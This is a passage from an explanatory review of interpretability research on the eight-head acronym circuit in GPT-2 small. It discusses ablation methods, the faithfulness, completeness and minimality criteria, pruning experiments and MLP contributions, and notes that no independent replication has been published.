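There is some evidence that the acronym paper's three groups (the letter mover heads, the previous-token heads, and 5.8 alone) reflect real similarities. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) swapped the weights of pairs of heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should make little difference. They scored each grouping by whether heads were more interchangeable within groups than between them, on a scale from −1 to 1. The published acronym grouping scored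 0.16, while random groupings averaged −0.18. However, the best grouping their AI system produced over repeated runs scored 0.30, so the published division may not be the most natural one.

Haklay and colleagues also warn that a label may fit a head only some of the time. Another study had classified a head in the model Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but on 150 samples of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. "Letter mover head" is likewise best understood as describing what a head does on these prompts. Editing head 9.9 to correct the model's acronyms could also affect how GPT-2 small completes names.

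## How complete is the eight-head circuit?

The patching experiments changed one component at a time, so they show which heads matter but not whether the eight heads are enough by themselves. García-Carrasco and colleagues tested this by disabling the rest of the model and measuring how well the circuit still predicted the letters.

### The ablation test

They disabled components by mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a set of prompts, here their own dataset. This removes information that varies between prompts, such as the letter to predict, while keeping what is the same on every prompt. The main alternative is zero ablation, which replaces the output with zeros. Wang and colleagues rejected it in the IOI study because later components may rely on a component's usual output and because they found the results noisy.

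With all 144 heads ablated, the average logit difference was negative. This is expected when the model has no information about the right letter, because the metric compares that letter with the strongest of 25 rivals. The researchers then restored the heads step by step. Head 8.11 alone raised the logit difference for the third letter from about −1 to about 2. With all eight heads restored, performance reached the full model's level, and the paper's introduction describes it as slightly better.

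Head 8.11 still added about 3 logits in the ablation test, where the later letter mover heads gave constant outputs. It must therefore raise the letter's score directly or through the MLPs. The weight test found only a faint copying pattern in 8.11, which suggested it might work mainly through those later heads, but that test probably underestimates it.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

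Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F(X) the average logit difference when everything outside the set X is mean-ablated. C \ K is the circuit without the heads in K.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small, so the circuit should perform about as well as the model.
- Completeness: |F(M \ K) − F(C \ K)| should be small for *every* set K of heads in the circuit, so the two should also respond alike to damage.
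- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there should be *some* set K of the other heads such that removing v from C \ K changes F considerably.

Completeness matters because a model may have two separate circuits that can each do the task, and either one is faithful by itself. If C is the first circuit and K is all of C, then C \ K is empty and can't do the task, but M \ K still can because it contains the second circuit.

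The IOI circuit was reasonably faithful, recovering 87% of the model's logit difference. On the minimality test, every head changed the score by at least 1% of its original value. The circuit failed the hardest completeness test, in which the researchers searched for damaging sets K one head at a time. These sets produced gaps of up to 3.09 logits, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56.

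The acronym test measures only faithfulness. The score kept rising as the heads were restored in sequence, which is some incidental evidence of minimality, but two or three heads account for nearly all of the rise. Completeness is untested. A simple first check would be to ablate the four letter mover heads in the otherwise intact model and see whether it still completes acronyms. When Wang and colleagues did the equivalent for IOI, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Patching one head at a time could easily have missed similar backups for acronyms.

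### Pruning the model to two heads

The same researchers returned to the task in a paper presented at AAAI 2025. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, tried to cut GPT-2 small down to the parts that a single task needs. For acronyms, they tested only the third letter. Their algorithm works backwards from the last layer:

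1. It mean-ablates one component.
2. It measures how much further this moves the model's predictions from those of the original GPT-2 small, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
3. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, it removes the component permanently and puts its average output in its place. Otherwise it keeps the component.

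When the algorithm could remove only attention heads, it kept two heads and all twelve MLPs. Over five runs with different batches of prompts, the pruned models averaged 99.92% accuracy, which the paper reports as a gain of 9.28 percentage points. The full model's accuracy was therefore about 90.6%, meaning GPT-2 small gets the third letter wrong on roughly one prompt in eleven. The first study does not give this figure.

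The two heads were not always from the published circuit. On average, the pruned models contained 20% of the eight heads (with a standard deviation of 6.85 points) and 0.30% of the other 136. Since every run kept two heads, a run could contain two of the eight (25%) or one (12.5%). Three runs of the first kind and two of the second give

(3 × 25% + 2 × 12.5%) / 5 = 20%,

with the reported standard deviation. The two heads from outside the circuit then make up 2 / (5 × 136) = 0.29% of the possible false positives, which matches the reported figure apart from rounding. So in two of the five runs, the algorithm kept a head that the first study had left out.

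A pruned model with only two heads cannot have a false positive rate above 2/136, or 1.5%, whichever heads they are. The low rate is therefore weak evidence that the pruned models contain the most important heads, though García-Carrasco and colleagues interpret it that way. The overlap with the published circuit is more informative, since eight of the ten heads kept across the runs belong to it, compared with about one in eighteen expected by chance. The two studies therefore agree fairly well on which heads are important, but not on how many the task needs.

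The paper gives two main reasons for the low overlap. Some of the eight heads contribute very little, so the algorithm can discard them. Others may matter when researchers replace their outputs with those from an altered prompt, but not when they use the average output instead. The paper also mentions the choice of metric, the order of ablation and human judgement. The restriction to the third letter probably matters too, since a head that helps mainly with the first letter has no value in this test.

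The outside heads are harder to dismiss because they suggest that at least one other head can replace a member of the circuit. A completeness test should reveal this kind of redundancy. However, the outside heads could also result only from the order in which the algorithm removes heads.

### A circuit that outperforms the model

The pruned models' 99.92% accuracy is good for someone who wants a small model that completes acronyms, but more awkward for someone who wants to explain GPT-2 small. The full model was wrong on about 9.4% of prompts and the pruned models on 0.08%. Even if the full model also made every error the pruned models made, they would reproduce fewer than 1% of its mistakes.

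Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found a milder version of this problem in the IOI circuit. They compared the circuit's answers with the model's separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. Under mean ablation, the published circuit recovered 95.6% of the model's logit difference (after subtracting the score of an empty circuit) but reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. Circuits found by three automated methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors, although all three methods were designed to match the model's output rather than the correct answer. The pruning algorithm for acronyms was also designed to match the model's output, but this does not guarantee that a circuit will share the model's errors.

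The missing errors can come from heads outside the circuit. Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to add back at particular positions, and 63 additions raised error reproduction on new prompts from 14% to 75%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Some of the additions carried information about the object in the sentence, such as the "bone" in "gave a bone to", which changed how the circuit's own heads chose between the names. Something similar could explain the acronym errors. The earlier finding that 10.10 often pushes towards Q does not show whether the error starts in 10.10 or in an omitted head that gives it misleading input.

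Removing the other heads can also make the task easier. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the IOI circuit on prompts that mention both names twice. The circuit supposedly works by discarding the repeated name, which should fail on these prompts, yet it scored 2.72 logits against the full model's 2.12. Nainani and colleagues traced the advantage to the ablation, which blocks paths through which other tokens could interfere in the full model. This leaves the circuit focused on the name it needs to reject.

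A metric can at least avoid rewarding a circuit for this. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, propose the score

1 − min( |L(M) − L(C)| / |L(M) − L(M′)|, 1 ),

where L(M) and L(C) are the performance of the model and the circuit on a prompt, and L(M′) is the model's performance on an altered prompt that lacks the key information. If the model scores 2 on the original and 0 on the altered prompt, a circuit that scores 2.2 gets 0.9, and so does one that scores 1.8. The usual ratio would give 1.1 and 0.9.

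Applying the metric to each prompt can also give a different result from applying it only to the average. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the IOI circuit matches the model well on average but poorly on many individual prompts, because scores far above and far below the model's partly cancel out. The first acronym study reports only averages for its ablation test, so the same could be true of the eight heads.

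Researchers can reasonably use a circuit to explain only how a model succeeds, and treat its errors as interference from unrelated parts of the network. But this approach supports only the claim that a few heads are able to complete the acronyms, not that they determine what GPT-2 small writes.

### How much do the MLPs do?

The pruned model still had all twelve MLPs, which contain about two-thirds of GPT-2 small's parameters, not counting the embeddings. Describing it as having two heads leaves out most of what remained.

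When the algorithm could also remove MLPs, accuracy fell to 78.64%, 12 points below the full model. These smaller models kept about four heads on average and, judging by their size, about six MLPs. Since they had more heads than the 99.92% models, the drop in accuracy most likely comes from the missing MLPs. Pruning MLPs did less damage on the other two tasks in the study, where accuracy was 96.5% on IOI and 99.8% on greater-than, although the thresholds and final sizes differed.

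This seems to contradict the first study, in which patching the MLPs had no important effect. The likely reason is that several MLPs can share a function, so the model can work without any one of them but not without many at once. In IOI, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still performed well when they disabled any single MLP other than the first, but could no longer do the task when they disabled all the MLPs after the first layer.

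It is unclear whether the first acronym study ablated the MLPs when it tested the eight heads. The paper says that the researchers ablated "every other component", which would include the MLPs, but it describes the empty circuit as "ablating every head", and its conclusion refers only to heads. The pruning results make it more plausible that the researchers ablated only heads. About four heads with six MLPs fell well short of the full model, so it would be surprising if eight heads matched it with no working MLPs. If only heads were ablated, the test shows that the eight heads and twelve MLPs together are sufficient, and what the MLPs contribute is still unknown.

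In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied what MLPs do in acronym prediction, which the GPT-2 study explains less well. They examined how a different language model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". They replaced the model's MLPs with a substitute built from more interpretable features, and traced how features for the words led to features that promote the letters. Because they kept the attention patterns fixed, their method doesn't show how the heads find the words, which the GPT-2 study explains better. The comparison is only suggestive, since the models differ and, as Wu and Barez point out, such substitutes often reproduce a model's internal activity imperfectly.

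### What the averages leave in place

Mean ablation can leave positional signals intact on this dataset, because every prompt has the same layout, with the third word's initial always the seventh token. For example, a head outside the circuit might attend less to BOS from C3 than from C1, and head 8.11 might use that difference to tell the words apart. The difference is much the same on every prompt, so it is also present in the head's average outputs at the two positions. Ablating the head would therefore preserve the signal if the researchers averaged each position separately, as Wang and colleagues did for IOI.

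The same applies to any other head that helps to find the right word. In this dataset, the third letter is always the initial at the seventh token, so constant outputs from these heads may be enough to direct the copying. This could explain why the pruned models work without the three previous-token heads or 5.8. The ablation test is therefore much better evidence for the copying step than for the explanation of how the heads locate the letter to copy.

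Wang and colleagues took more care over this in the IOI study, computing their averages on sentences with three different names instead of one repeated name. Averages from the original sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, which is part of what the model has to work out. For acronyms, one could compute the averages on prompts of varying length, or with the words at different distances from the start, so that the averages no longer reveal each word's position.

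It is unclear whether the check with invented words addresses the problem. Those words had between one and three tokens after the initial, but the first study doesn't report whether the researchers repeated the ablation test on them or mixed different lengths in the same average. In their pruning paper, they note that most ablation methods cannot use prompts of different lengths.

García-Carrasco and colleagues acknowledge part of this in the appendix to that paper. They write that heads outside the acronym circuit supply some of the positional information it uses, and that zero ablation makes the pruning algorithm keep such heads. With zero ablation, they could shrink the model by at most 20% before accuracy dropped sharply. Each head has about 0.23% of the parameters, so if the algorithm removed only heads, about 58 of the 144 had to stay, compared with two under mean ablation.

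Most of those 58 heads probably have no specific role in acronyms. Zero ablation can put later components into states that don't normally occur, and the results varied considerably between runs. The number of heads that GPT-2 small uses for the task may well lie between the two figures, but it also depends on what counts as part of the task. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer built to calculate what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about position. The connection is essential under zero ablation, but replacing its value with one from another input makes no difference, because the positions are the same. They conclude that a circuit is well defined only if one specifies how everything else is ablated.

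### Other prompts and independent replication

The evidence for the circuit comes almost entirely from one sentence frame. Ordinary acronyms can have two letters or five, follow a long passage of text, or skip small words, as "FBI" skips the "of" in "Federal Bureau of Investigation". The last case would be a useful test, because a head that just attended to the next word after "Bureau" would attend to "of" instead of "Investigation".

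Nainani and colleagues give some reason to expect the circuit to carry over. When they searched for new IOI circuits on their altered prompts, they found all the same heads, and between 85% and 92% of the connections were the same. But the original circuit's performance on those prompts was far from the model's, so shared heads do not guarantee that a circuit remains faithful.

No independent replication of the acronym circuit appears to have been published. The pruning study partly confirms the circuit, but it comes from the same three researchers and uses the same dataset. Haklay and colleagues tested how interchangeable the heads are to examine the circuit's division into groups, but they did not test whether these are the right eight heads. A replication would be inexpensive, since GPT-2 small is freely available and García-Carrasco and colleagues ran all their pruning experiments, on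 three tasks, in about 72 hours on a single consumer graphics card.
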